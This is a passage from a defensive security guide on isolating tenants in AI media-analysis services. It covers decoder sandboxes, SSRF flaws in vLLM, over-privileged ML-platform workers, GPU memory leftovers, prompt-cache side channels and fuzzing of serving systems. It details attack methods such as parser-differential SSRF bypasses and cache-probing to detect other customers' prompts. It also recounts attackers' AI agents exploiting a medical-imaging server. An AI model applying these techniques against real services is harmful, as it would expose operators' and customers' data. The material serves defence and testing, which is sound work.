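Many services decode each upload and save the result as a new file in a simple format, which every later stage uses instead of the original. This re-encoding removes the original's odd headers, unused streams and malformed data.

The service has to decode a file before it can re-encode it, and decoding is the dangerous step. In the forum attack, the conversion step exposed libheif to the upload. In the WordPress study, the re-encoded copies also carried the server's memory back to the attacker.

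Re-encoding can still protect the stages that come after it. Suppose five stages of a service each open the customer's file with a different library. If one converter opens it first and the other stages accept only the converter's output, an attacker has one decoder to attack instead of five. A compromised converter can still write a malicious file, so its output should be as simple as possible. Raw pixels are best because they have no headers to misread, though their values may be wrong. If the service reduces every frame to 448×448, its 32 frames must total exactly 19,267,584 bytes, and the next stage can reject output of any other size without interpreting it.

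All of this depends on isolating the converter. If it ran inside the inference server, an attacker who exploited it would also get access to the model and other customers' prompts.

### Single-use sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a compromised worker can read, change or contact. To meet the second claim, the decoder's sandbox should have no network connection and no stored passwords. If the service accepts links, a separate worker should fetch the file, because the network access needed to download files can also let a decoder send data out.

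Hacktron recommends sandboxes that last for a single job. This limits leaks because a worker that has never opened another customer's file has none of that customer's pictures in memory.

It also makes a leak and an overflow much harder to combine. In both the vLLM and WordPress cases, the attacker could learn an address from one request and use it in another because the server kept the same memory layout between them. If each file gets a newly started process, an address leaked by the first file is useless for the second. The attacker then needs a single file that leaks an address and uses it during the same decoding run, which is much harder to make, though not impossible.

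The process has to be started from scratch, not copied from another. Many servers create workers by copying a running parent process, and the copies inherit its memory layout. Tiron notes that shared library addresses in the WordPress test changed only when PHP's parent process restarted. Testers can check for this by recording where a hundred successive workers load their libraries in a test copy of the service. If the addresses repeat from one job to the next, the service is reusing a layout.

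A small virtual machine is a stronger sandbox than a software container. A container shares the machine's operating-system kernel with everything else running there, so a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but it uses more memory and usually takes longer to start. If starting one takes 0.2 seconds, the delay hardly matters for twenty minutes of video, but it triples the time for a picture that takes 0.1 seconds. The operator can avoid this delay by starting some sandboxes in advance, as long as each handles one job and then shuts down.

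Decoding is harder to isolate on a GPU than on a CPU because the worker needs access to the GPU's driver, a large and privileged piece of software that other workers on the machine also use. An operator who decodes on CPUs instead will need more of them.

A sandbox is the best protection against undiscovered flaws because it does not depend on knowing where they are. A service still needs other defences, because an attacker who can run code inside the sandbox can try to break out of it. Keeping decoders up to date and accepting only a few formats reduce how often attackers manage to run code there.

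The service should also count decoder failures for each customer and keep enough information to investigate them. Damaged recordings cause some failures, so one crash means little, but dozens from one account within a few minutes are reason to pause the account and investigate. To test this, the operator can provide a test copy of the service with a harmless file that always makes the worker stop. Testers then submit the file repeatedly and record how many crashes occur before someone responds.

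## Keeping customers' accounts, files and computing apart

Sandboxes protect customers when an attacker takes over a worker. But a service can also give one customer's footage to another while every worker runs exactly as designed, simply because no code checks who is asking. Tenant separation covers both situations. For the example service, it consists of two claims:

1. No tenant can read or change another tenant's data.
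2. No tenant's results depend on another tenant's actions.

The second claim is easy to forget, but a rival who can't read the shop's summaries could still do harm by causing them to omit a theft. A summary's content should depend only on the shop's own video and settings and the approved model. Other tenants may still slow the shop's job down.

### Four strengths of boundary

Operators can separate tenants in several ways, and stronger boundaries cost more.

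| Boundary | What an attacker must break | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared process | One mistake in the service's own code | Almost nothing |
| Software containers | The shared operating-system kernel, or the tools that set containers up | A little memory and start-up time |
| Small virtual machines | The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines | Memory for extra kernels, and slower starts |
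| Dedicated hardware | The network, storage or management systems that still connect the machines | Machines that are idle most of the time |

Dedicated hardware for every customer is usually far too expensive. Suppose 200 customers each keep an accelerator busy 3 per cent of the time. Giving each customer an accelerator would take 200, but their combined work would fill only six, so a shared pool of ten would serve them with some room for busy periods.

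A service can use different boundaries at different stages. The example service could decode each file in its own virtual machine, but it can't do the same at the model step without giving up batching. At that step, keeping customers' data apart depends on the inference server's own code. A hospital that won't accept this can pay for its own accelerators.

If the front end requests the wrong customer's file, the storage system will supply it, however well these boundaries separate the machines.

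### Checking who owns a job

The example service gives each upload a job number, which the customer's program uses to collect the result. The front end has to check that the API key is valid and that the job belongs to the key's owner. Programmers often leave out the ownership check, which lets an attacker collect another customer's result by changing the job number in an ordinary request. OWASP puts this mistake first in its 2023 list of API risks, under the name "broken object level authorization".

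Long random job numbers are impractical to guess. With 122 random bits and 10 million stored jobs, an attacker who makes one guess a second for a year has less than one chance in 10²² of hitting a real job. But job numbers appear in logs, emails and support tickets, where people don't treat them as secrets.

Microsoft's Cosmos DB database had this problem in its notebooks, which are pages for writing and running code. According to Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of a security course, the notebook service required an identifier but never checked who was using it. Anyone with a customer's identifier could read and change the notebook and run code in its software container. Microsoft fixed the flaw in two days by requiring an authorisation token.

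Some links need to work without a key, for example so that a shop can show a thumbnail on its web page. The service can sign such a link and give it an expiry time, but anyone who obtains the link can use it until then. A 15-minute limit reduces this risk, but pictures linked in a report will no longer load when a manager opens it the next morning.

A media-analysis service can also expose a customer's files to other customers when the files are in the customer's own cloud storage. For example, a shop may give the service permission to read its storage folder. If another customer submits that folder's address, the service can open it and may return a summary of the shop's footage. The service therefore has to record which customer registered each folder and refuse requests for it from anyone else.

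The safest design looks up all files and jobs through one function that always requires both the item's number and the tenant's identity. The function takes the identity from the API key, never from an account number in the request. Support staff also need to see customers' jobs, so the operator has to build them a separate, logged route.

### A test with two accounts

Testers can check ownership with two accounts of their own, A and B. They upload a clip of someone reading a random phrase from account B and record every identifier and link the service returns. They then try to use those identifiers and links from account A.

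| Request from account A | Correct outcome | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Read B's result | The same "not found" as for a job that doesn't exist | The service looks up jobs without checking the owner |
| Cancel or delete B's job | "Not found", and B's job still finishes | The service checks ownership only for reading |
| Start a new job on B's uploaded file | A refusal | The service checks jobs but not their input files |
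| Ask for one of A's jobs and one of B's together | Only A's result | The service checks only the first item in a list |
| Use A's key with B's account number | A's own data, or a refusal | The service trusts an account number that the customer supplied |

If the service returns a different error for B's job than for a missing job, A can tell that B's job exists. If job numbers also run in sequence, A can estimate how many videos the whole service handles.

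Testers should repeat each request with B's key and with no key. The requests with B's key have to succeed, since otherwise a broken test could look like a secure service. With six identifiers, five actions and three choices of key, the test takes 90 requests, or 90 seconds at the example service's limit, so an operator can easily run it before every release.

Each time A tries to change something, the testers check the job again through B's account. A service might delete the file and then return an error, which would look to A like a correct refusal.

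This test finds missing checks but can miss mix-ups that happen only under load. To look for those, both accounts submit hundreds of clips at once, each with a different spoken phrase, and cancel some of them halfway through. If a phrase from A's clips appears in B's transcripts, the second claim is false. Neither test covers parts of the service that customers don't call directly, such as the search page that support staff use.

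### Links that lead inside the operator's network

The machine that fetches customers' links is a target for server-side request forgery because it may have access to databases, management pages and other systems that customers can't reach. It may also have access to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine gets information about itself, often including temporary credentials.

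vLLM had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-6242, in every version from 0.5.0 up to 0.11.0. It downloaded images, audio and video from links without adequate limits on the host, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025). vLLM did have a setting that restricted which local files a request could open, but it had no effect on network addresses.

Even if the server never returns the page it fetched, an attacker can use response times and error messages to learn which internal addresses are in use. The request itself can also do damage. In OSV's example, a forged internal message about how full the KV cache is could make llm-d, software that runs vLLM across many machines, wrongly add or remove machines, or even shut the system down.

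The fix was a list of allowed hosts, which the operator has to fill in. If the operator upgrades without filling it in, the server can still contact internal addresses.

The check on that list then failed too, because of a flaw made public in January 2026 as CVE-2026-24779. Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector* traces the flaw to two parsers that followed different standards and handled backslashes differently. vLLM used one parser to find the host name in a link and compare it with the list. It then passed the original link to a download library, which found the host name again with the other parser. For certain links, the check therefore approved one host while the download went to another.

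The fix changed the parser used for the check, but one of vLLM's two download functions used a third parser, which also treated backslashes differently. OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026) describes the resulting bypass. Two later flaws avoided the check entirely. vLLM's batch-processing program downloaded links without validating them, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753*. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) covers one model's own image and audio loader, which ignored the limits on hosts and local files. A customer could use the loader to read any file that the vLLM process could open, which on a shared server might include other customers' uploads.

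| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | No adequate limit on hosts | 0.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-24779 | The check and the download read links differently | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | The same mistake, with another parser | 0.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-34753 | The bulk-job program had no check | 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-73560 | One model's loader bypassed the check | 0.26.0 |

(The version for CVE-2026-24779 comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute. OSV's entry for the bypass starts at 0.15.1, so it isn't clear how well the versions in between protected anyone.)

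### Checking the address that the server will contact

A check on a link is reliable only if the download uses exactly what the check approved. Replacing one parser with another doesn't ensure this, because two programs can disagree about a link in many ways besides backslashes.

The check and the download can reach different addresses even if both read the link identically. A machine has to look up a host name's numerical address before contacting it, and the name's owner controls which address the lookup returns. The owner can give a harmless public address during the check and an internal one when the download begins. An approved host can also redirect the download elsewhere.

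A safer fetcher would work as follows:

1. Read the link once, and refuse any that contains unusual characters or parts.
2. Compare the host name with the allowed list.
3. Look up the numerical address, and refuse internal ones.
4. Connect to that same address, without another lookup.
5. Refuse redirects, or put each new link through all the same steps.

The network should also block the fetcher from internal addresses, including the metadata service. A firewall acts on the address the machine contacts, so it works however the parsers interpret a link. It would have stopped requests to internal systems in all five vLLM cases, but it would not have prevented local files from being read in the last one.

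OSV argues against leaving this protection to the surrounding system, because that system can't easily tell vLLM's own internal traffic from requests caused by a customer's link. This is a good reason not to rely on a firewall around an inference server that also downloads media. Downloading the media on a separate machine largely solves the problem. That machine needs to reach only the public internet and one place to deliver the file, so the firewall can block everything else.

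A list of allowed hosts is harder to use when customers keep videos on their own websites. Each customer could register a few hosts in advance, though this takes some extra setup. Without a list, the fetcher depends on its address checks and the firewall.

Operators have little time to install fixes. According to The Hacker News (2026), GitHub disclosed a similar flaw in LMDeploy, another program for running models, on 21 April 2026. LMDeploy's image loader did not check for internal addresses. Sysdig recorded the first attack on its decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes after the disclosure. In one eight-minute session, the attacker used the image loader to look for a metadata service, two databases and an administration page behind the server.

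To test for this, the operator puts a harmless listening program at an internal address, and the testers submit links to it. If the listener records any connection, the protection has failed, even if the service correctly told the customer that it refused the link. The testers repeat this everywhere the service accepts a link, including bulk jobs and the addresses where it sends finished results. They should also try media playlists, which can contain further links that a decoder follows automatically.

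If the listener receives no connection, testers know only that the service didn't contact that address. The firewall might block that address but still allow connections to a database added last week. Testers can cover more by running a program on the fetcher that tries to connect to every internal system on the operator's list, but this won't test systems missing from the list.

### Workers that hold too many permissions

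When an attacker takes over a worker, for instance through a decoder flaw, the damage depends on the worker's permissions. Research on managed machine-learning platforms is useful here because those platforms let customers run their own code, so the researchers could start with the kind of access that an attacker on a media-analysis service would have only after a break-in.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes a test that began with only a free trial account on an unnamed provider's platform. The testers deployed a model that ran code of their choice. From the model's software container, they could reach the provider's internal services and databases. The container was working normally, but nobody had cut it off from the internal network.

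Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Both let code use permissions that Google had given to its own automated accounts:

- Training jobs ran under an account that could read and write all the storage in the customer's project, which is the set of cloud resources that belong together under one owner. A user who had permission only to start a training job could therefore reach all of that data.
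- A model that the researchers had altered could copy every other model deployed in the project. These included customised language models for which Google's web page had disabled the export button. The storage behind the page did not enforce the same restriction.

Google has fixed both flaws. In demonstrating the second, Palo Alto Networks copied models only within its own test project, though the security course describes the copying as theft from competitors. As far as this research shows, the boundary between Google's customers held. The example service is more exposed because its operator keeps all customers' files in one project, where a worker with the same permissions could read every customer's footage.

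Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes how researchers from the security firm Wiz crossed from one customer's environment into others' on other platforms. On SAP AI Core, they started from an ordinary training job and found internal services that required no login. One of these gave them control of the whole cluster of machines, and with it other customers' cloud credentials. They also found shared storage that held training data in folders named after customers.

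On Replicate, which hosts models, Wiz researchers reached a queue carrying all customers' requests without leaving the group of software containers assigned to their job. Their container shared a network connection with a neighbouring one that had already logged in to the queue. Through that connection, an attacker could have read other customers' prompts and changed their results, which would have broken both separation claims. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, an uploaded dataset led to code execution on production workers at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

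An inference server that runs on several machines can create the same sort of opening. The machines exchange KV caches and other data, and vLLM does not secure this traffic by default. PyTorch, which handles much of the traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. A compromised decoder on the same network might read or interfere with other customers' requests without going through the web interface, so decoders and model machines need separate networks.

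### The attack on a medical-imaging server

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans with the help of AI. In September 2026, attackers broke into one at a university in East Asia. Amazon's security researchers found the attackers' control panel open on the internet and published an account in November. They linked the attackers to China with moderate confidence.

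*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes attackers who gave a team of AI agents a list of university servers and told it to gain the ability to run commands. Most attempts failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. On the MONAI Label server, they went from mapping the application to writing files in about 11 minutes.

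The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a request reach outside its intended folder. MONAI Label added a file identifier from the request to the path of its storage folder, then saved the upload at the resulting location without checking that it was still inside the folder. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the default installation required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could use the flaw.

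At first, this only let the agents write files wherever the server's account could. In a later session, they used it to run their own code as root, which gave them full control of the machine. The Hacker News cautions that the result might differ on other MONAI Label servers, since much depends on the permissions of the account that runs them. The code's root access suggests that this server had far more privileges than it needed to label scans.

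*Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers then used the same flaw to breach a second university. According to The Hacker News, Amazon believes this happened but has not confirmed it.

The developers added a check to the source code on 19 October but had not released a fixed version by 21 November. On 23 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it. In the meantime, operators could block outside access to the server and switch on its login.

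The server belonged to a single university, so the attack did not cross between tenants. But on the example service, the same mistake could let one customer replace another's video before a worker analyses it. The shop would then get an accurate summary of the wrong footage, and the attacker would not need to run any code.

A service can avoid this by choosing every storage name itself and keeping the customer's file name only as a label. The server's account should also have no permission to change program files, so that a stray write can't turn into running code. Testers can use a copy of the service to try identifiers that would lead outside the folder, and watch the disk for new files in the wrong places.

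### Permissions for one job

A stolen credential does the least damage when it gives access to very little. Suppose the example service handles 40,000 jobs a day and keeps results for 30 days. A worker with a general storage password could read 1.2 million results. If the worker instead gets a new credential for each job, which can only read that job's input and write its result and expires when the job ends, an attacker who takes over the worker can read only one file, which they probably uploaded themselves.

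The system that issues these 40,000 credentials a day becomes an attractive target, so it should run on separate machines and never open customers' files. Encrypting each tenant's files with a different key adds protection only if a worker can't get all the keys on request.

To test this, the operator lets the testers run a harmless program inside a worker while it handles a job for account A. The program lists the credentials it can find and tries each one on a file belonging to account B. It also tries to contact the metadata service, other workers and the job queue. The testers repeat this in every type of worker, because a well-confined decoder is little evidence that the transcription worker is also well confined.

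If the program reads B's file, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the testers have shown that the permissions they tried are narrow enough. They may still have missed a credential that appears in memory for only a few seconds, or an account that can grant itself more permissions. The test also doesn't rule out unknown flaws in the kernel or hypervisor that would let an attacker escape the worker.

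### Leftover memory and software containers on shared accelerators

Accelerators reuse memory constantly. If nobody clears it between jobs, the next program may be able to read what the last one left behind.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that data left in GPU memory could expose a chatbot's answers. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast area called local memory. On one AMD card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a piece of work, adding up to about 181 MB over one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, which was enough to reconstruct the answer. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

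The attacker in that research had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Customers of the example service can't do that unless they first take over a worker, so an accidental leak inside the inference server is more likely to affect them. The server usually doesn't clear GPU memory between requests, so it can leak data from earlier requests, just as a decoder can when it fills only part of a picture.

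Clearing the memory takes little time. An accelerator that can write 2 TB a second would clear the example service's 32 frames (199 MB at 1920×1080) in about a tenth of a millisecond. Clearing 80 GB would take 40 milliseconds, which is acceptable when a machine passes from one customer to another but too slow to do before every token.

Testers can look for leftover data by sending frames with a distinctive pattern from account B, then searching newly assigned GPU memory for that pattern during a job for account A. They need to repeat the test many times because other work may overwrite the pattern first. If 300 independent attempts find nothing, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the pattern remains in fewer than 1 per cent of such jobs. A service running 40,000 such jobs a day could still have hundreds of leaks daily. The search also misses data that the model has turned into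 other numbers.

Software containers bring a separate risk because they need special tools to use a GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) describes a flaw in one such tool, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Part of the toolkit ran with full privileges on the machine but accepted settings from the container's image, the package from which the container starts. Someone who could supply an image could therefore take over the machine and reach every other customer's work on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

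This is a serious problem for a platform that runs customers' images. The example service runs only its operator's images, and the flaw took effect when a software container started, so an attacker who had taken over a running decoder would also have needed a way to change an image. That is plausible, since Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes earlier research on Hugging Face in which an internal image store let one customer's build process overwrite everyone's images. Workers should therefore have no permission to write to the image store, and machines should refuse images that the operator hasn't signed.

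Testers need to check the toolkit and GPU driver on the machine itself, since a scan of the software containers won't find them. Current versions rule out only known flaws. For stronger protection, the operator can give a virtual machine sole use of a whole GPU, so someone who escapes from a container is still inside the virtual machine. If only one tenant uses that virtual machine, it holds no other tenant's data for the attacker to find. This arrangement also protects against programs that flip bits in neighbouring GPU memory, but the operator again pays for accelerators that are idle most of the day.

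## Shared caches and batches inside the model server

Even if a service checks the owner of every file and confines every worker, its tenants still share the inference server's scheduler, KV cache and stored results from earlier requests. One tenant can affect others through these shared parts by sending only valid requests.

The harm can take three forms:

- *Disclosure*: one customer learns something about what another customer sent.
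- *Corruption*: one customer's request changes another customer's answer.
- *Interference*: one customer's request delays the others far more than its size would explain.

Disclosure and corruption break the separation claims, while severe interference breaks the availability claim.

### How a fast reply reveals an earlier request

A language model computes the key and value for each token from that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin identically, their keys and values are identical up to the first difference. A server can compute these shared keys and values once and reuse them, which is called prompt caching or prefix caching. The first output token for the second prompt then arrives sooner because the model has fewer input tokens to process.

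If the example service's model reads 10,000 tokens a second, the 8,256 tokens of a video's frames take about 0.8 seconds. Most of that wait disappears if someone sent the same frames after the same instructions a few minutes earlier. An attacker who has a copy of the video can submit it and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer sent the video recently, but it doesn't identify the customer.

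This leak is narrow for images because the attacker needs exactly the same pixels. Nobody could guess the shop's footage, but a company could check whether a scan of its confidential memo had reached a service that journalists use.

Text is easier to guess. An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try several next words, keep the one that gets the fastest reply and continue from there. The prompts of a media-analysis service contain transcripts and subtitles, but a cache match has to start at the prompt's first token. If the frames come before the transcript, an attacker needs the frames to test guesses about the transcript.

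Other stored results may not depend on the order of the prompt. A server can keep the vision encoder's output for each picture, and a service can keep finished summaries. If the service returns a stored summary for a repeated file, it also skips the decoding, which could save ten seconds, a difference an attacker could notice without precise timing.

The attacker's own request also puts the picture in the cache, so a second request will be fast regardless of what other customers did. The attacker therefore gets only one useful measurement per picture until the server discards the entry.

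### Audits of prompt caching

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used two accounts:

1. The victim's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters. It may have to send it several times, because a provider can spread requests over servers with separate caches.
2. The attacker's account sends a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. It asks for a single token of output, so the response time is the time to the first token.
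3. For comparison, the attacker's account also sends completely new random prompts.

They collected 250 timings of each kind and tested whether the two sets differed. They counted a provider as caching only if a difference that large had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without caching.

Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache among all their customers. Still, the timing of a single reply did not reliably show whether a prompt was cached. Timings taken by the client mostly identified cached prompts with an average precision of 0.71 to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. After Gu and colleagues reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

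A year later, Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found that three providers kept their customers' caches apart, but that a go-between undid this. OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that passes its customers' requests to many model providers. By default it uses its own account with each provider, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as one. Customers can also supply their own provider keys. In tests from November and December 2025, Fahey looked for signs that one customer's prompt was in the cache when another customer sent a similar one:

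| Provider | Reached directly | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sign | Reported reuse in every test | No sign |
| Fireworks | No sign | First token about 10% sooner | No sign |
| OpenAI | No sign | Reported reuse in 4.8% of tests | No sign |

The OpenAI result is weak by Fahey's standard, which required reuse in more than half of the tests. But the prompts were random, so even a few matches between accounts are hard to explain without some sharing.

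Timing was unnecessary for detecting cache hits on Groq and OpenAI, because their responses include the number of input tokens that came from the cache. Timing could also be misleading. When Fahey sent repeated prompts to Groq from one account, the cached ones took longer on average than new ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46), although the reported counts showed that caching worked. Testers should therefore check both the timing and the reported counts.

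These audits used text prompts, so they don't show how clear the signal would be for video, where fetching and decoding add their own delays.

### When one account serves every customer

Like OpenRouter, a media-analysis service that buys its model from an outside provider may check every customer's key carefully and then send all their prompts through one account.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that none assigned each customer a separate provider account by default. With a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of the gateways choose an account separately for each request. Adding accounts to such a gateway makes the leak worse, because each customer's prompts end up in more caches.

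Their test needs only four requests, and it works equally well for a picture. Account B plays the victim and account A the attacker. The numbers show how many input tokens the provider reports as cached, with 1,408 as the count that Sun and colleagues saw at OpenAI:

| Request | Separate caches | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| B sends a new, random prompt | 0 | 0 |
| A sends the same prompt | 0 | 1,408 |
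| B sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| A sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

The third request checks that caching works at all, and the fourth checks that the provider doesn't report cached tokens for every request. If B's repeat also shows zero cached tokens, the test is inconclusive.

Sun and colleagues applied this test to popular closed models on OpenRouter in August 2026. Of 28 models, 12 had at least one route that leaked between accounts, one showed no leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. The 12 accounted for about a third of the traffic to these models.

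Reading someone's prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. On one live route, the researchers recovered eight words in a row from a prompt they had planted, but they had chosen each word from a known list of four. That left only 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits. In real text, each word could be any of thousands, and a probe can land on a server that doesn't hold the victim's entry. An operator can't rely on these obstacles, because a provider could remove some of them just by improving its routing.

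Separate provider accounts would solve the problem if operators could get enough of them. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a service with 200 customers on one Anthropic organisation would have to put some of them in the same workspace.

Some providers also accept a namespace, a label that limits which requests can share a cache. At one provider, prompts leaked in all five trials when two customers shared an account and a namespace, and in none of five when either was different. But the provider does not document the namespace as a security boundary, so its behaviour could change. Intermediate software can also lose the label. In one gateway, the code for one provider gave each customer a separate label, while the code for another passed on a shared one. Testers should therefore repeat the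 four requests for every model and fallback route, and again after updates.

### A separate cache key for each tenant

An operator who runs the model can prevent these leaks by adding a different secret value for each tenant to the input before computing its cache key, the fingerprint the server uses to find a stored entry. Two tenants who send the same picture then get different keys, and neither can reach the other's entry.

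As with file lookups, the secret has to come from the authenticated account, never from the request. The same protection has to cover every cache, including stored encoder outputs and finished summaries, because separate KV caches are little use if tenants still share summaries.

Separate caches slow some jobs and use more memory. Suppose every prompt in the example service starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. With one shared cache, the model processes them once and the server reuses the result for everyone. With separate caches, each tenant's first job waits an extra 0.2 seconds while the model processes them again, and so does the first job after the server discards that tenant's copy. If all 200 tenants keep a copy, the copies hold 400,000 tokens, as many as the frames of 48 jobs. The server could otherwise use that memory to run more jobs at once.

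The service can avoid most of this by adding the tenant's secret only after the instructions. A match on the instructions reveals nothing, because every customer's prompt contains them. Sun and colleagues modelled this arrangement on recorded text requests and estimated that it raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent. Their estimate doesn't show how much slower replies would be.

Services with a lot of repeated media will lose more, because if 50 customers submit the same news clip, the model has to analyse it 50 times. Sharing results only for public clips would avoid some of this repetition, but it could still reveal a customer's private interest in a clip.

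Hiding the count of cached tokens removes the clearest signal but leaves the timing. Delaying fast replies to match slow ones would hide the timing too, but customers would lose the faster replies. Hiding both is still not enough if bills include a discount for cached tokens, because the discount also shows that a match occurred.

A key for each tenant doesn't separate the users within that tenant. When a video platform submits its users' clips under a single account, the clips all share a cache. A user could then learn about another user's upload if the platform shows how quickly its checks finished. The platform can pass on a separate label for each user, but then the server can reuse very little work.

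### Two pictures with one fingerprint

A cache can also return the wrong entry. vLLM had this fault in versions from 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-46722. vLLM computed an image's fingerprint from its pixel values alone, so two images with different widths and heights got the same fingerprint if they had the same values in the same order.

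Take six pixels that alternate between black and white:

```
2 wide, 3 high      3 wide, 2 high

■ □                 ■ □ ■
■ □                 □ ■ □
■ □
```

The first picture shows a vertical stripe and the second a chequered pattern, but both contain the sequence black, white, black, white, black, white. OSV gives the example of a 30×100 image and a 100×30 image. A server that had already processed one image in such a pair could reuse that work for the other and describe a picture the customer never sent.

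Videos had the same problem, because their pixel values can also fit into more than one shape. Audio was unaffected because vLLM reduced it to a single channel, and a list of sound samples has only one shape. Some image formats store each pixel as a number that refers to a separate table of colours. According to the advisory, these images can also collide if the fingerprint leaves out the table.

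OSV rates the severity as 4.2 out of 10, which seems fair for most services. To corrupt the shop's results, an attacker would need to know the exact pixels the shop would send. The risk is higher where the attacker controls both pictures. For example, an uploader might try to get a moderation service to reuse its result for a harmless picture on a different one.

A fingerprint can also collide because it is too short. LMCache is a program that stores KV caches outside the accelerator's memory so that servers can reuse and share them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* (2026) describes a 16-bit fingerprint for pictures and other media, with only 65,536 possible values. If the cache holds 1,000 different pictures, a new one has about a 1.5 per cent chance of sharing a fingerprint with one of them. The server would confuse the two only if the rest of the stored prompt also matched,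 which is likely in a service that uses the same instructions and picture size for every job.

GitLab lists versions up to 0.4.6 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), last changed on 28 October, extends the range to 0.5.4, so an operator who upgraded relying on GitLab's range may still have the flaw. The severity score is only 1.1 because the attack is difficult and requires access to the machine. That score is for a deliberate attack and doesn't account for two pictures colliding by accident.

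A long fingerprint of everything that can change the stored result would have prevented both flaws. For the example service, this means the pixels, dimensions, colour format, processing settings and model version, plus the tenant's secret. Testers can check the fingerprint by sending pairs of inputs that differ in only one of these and comparing each answer with the one from a test server that has its caches switched off. Any mismatch needs investigation, although small differences in wording can have a harmless cause.

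### Searching for faults that need several requests

Some faults appear only when several requests overlap in a particular way. A test that sends one request at a time can't reveal them, and an ordinary load test may show only that the server slowed down.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that looks for such faults. GRIEF changes a schedule of what several clients do and when, called a timed trace, instead of making small changes to a file as a decoder fuzzer does. In a trace, a client can send a request, cancel it, disconnect or wait.

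Each request in a trace has two labels. One identifies the request so that a later event can cancel it. The other identifies its prompt family, a group of requests with exactly the same text. If two answers from one family differ, the prompt can't be the reason.

GRIEF runs a trace on a live server and then alters the trace. It can shift the timing, add or remove events, or join parts of two traces. For instance, one part might fill the cache just before another puts the server under pressure. GRIEF keeps the traces that cause unusual delays or memory use and builds new traces from them.

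GRIEF then needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has found a failure. It uses three kinds:

- *Behaviour*: requests that time out or stall, first tokens that arrive much later than usual, damaged answers, and cache memory that the server fails to free.
- *Comparison*: answers to the same prompt that differ between runs.
- *Cache records*: signs inside the server that it reused a block of cache for the wrong request. This works only on servers that report such events.

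Language models make comparison difficult, because a correct server can give two different answers to the same prompt. Even if the model always picks its most probable token, tiny rounding differences can tip the balance between two nearly equal candidates. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It calculates

Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token)

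with both probabilities taken from the replay. If the replay gave its own token a probability of 0.41 and the original 0.40, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding is a good explanation. With 0.90 and 0.001, Δ is 6.8, so something else probably changed the answer. GRIEF dismisses a case if the original token was among the top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. For an anomaly in the cache records, it requires the same result in at least two thirds of repeated runs.

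Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang and found:

| Kind of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or wrongly shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or stall | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These add up to 13, although the paper's headline total is 15. The number of confirmed faults is more useful, and it matches the headline count of ten.

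A crash in SGLang servers that used adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model, shows why the timing matters. GRIEF found it in about two minutes, with a trace of 53 events. The server accepted each kind of request in the trace without trouble, but together they left the scheduler with a wrong record of which adapters were loaded, and the server shut down. It had answered other requests normally just before the crash, so the logs didn't help find the cause. To investigate such a crash, an operator needs a record of when every recent request arrived and ended, with its size and settings.

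### A disputed case of changed answers

In the most worrying result, answers changed without any error message. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B school maths problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger a suspected cache fault in vLLM. They repeated each condition ten times.

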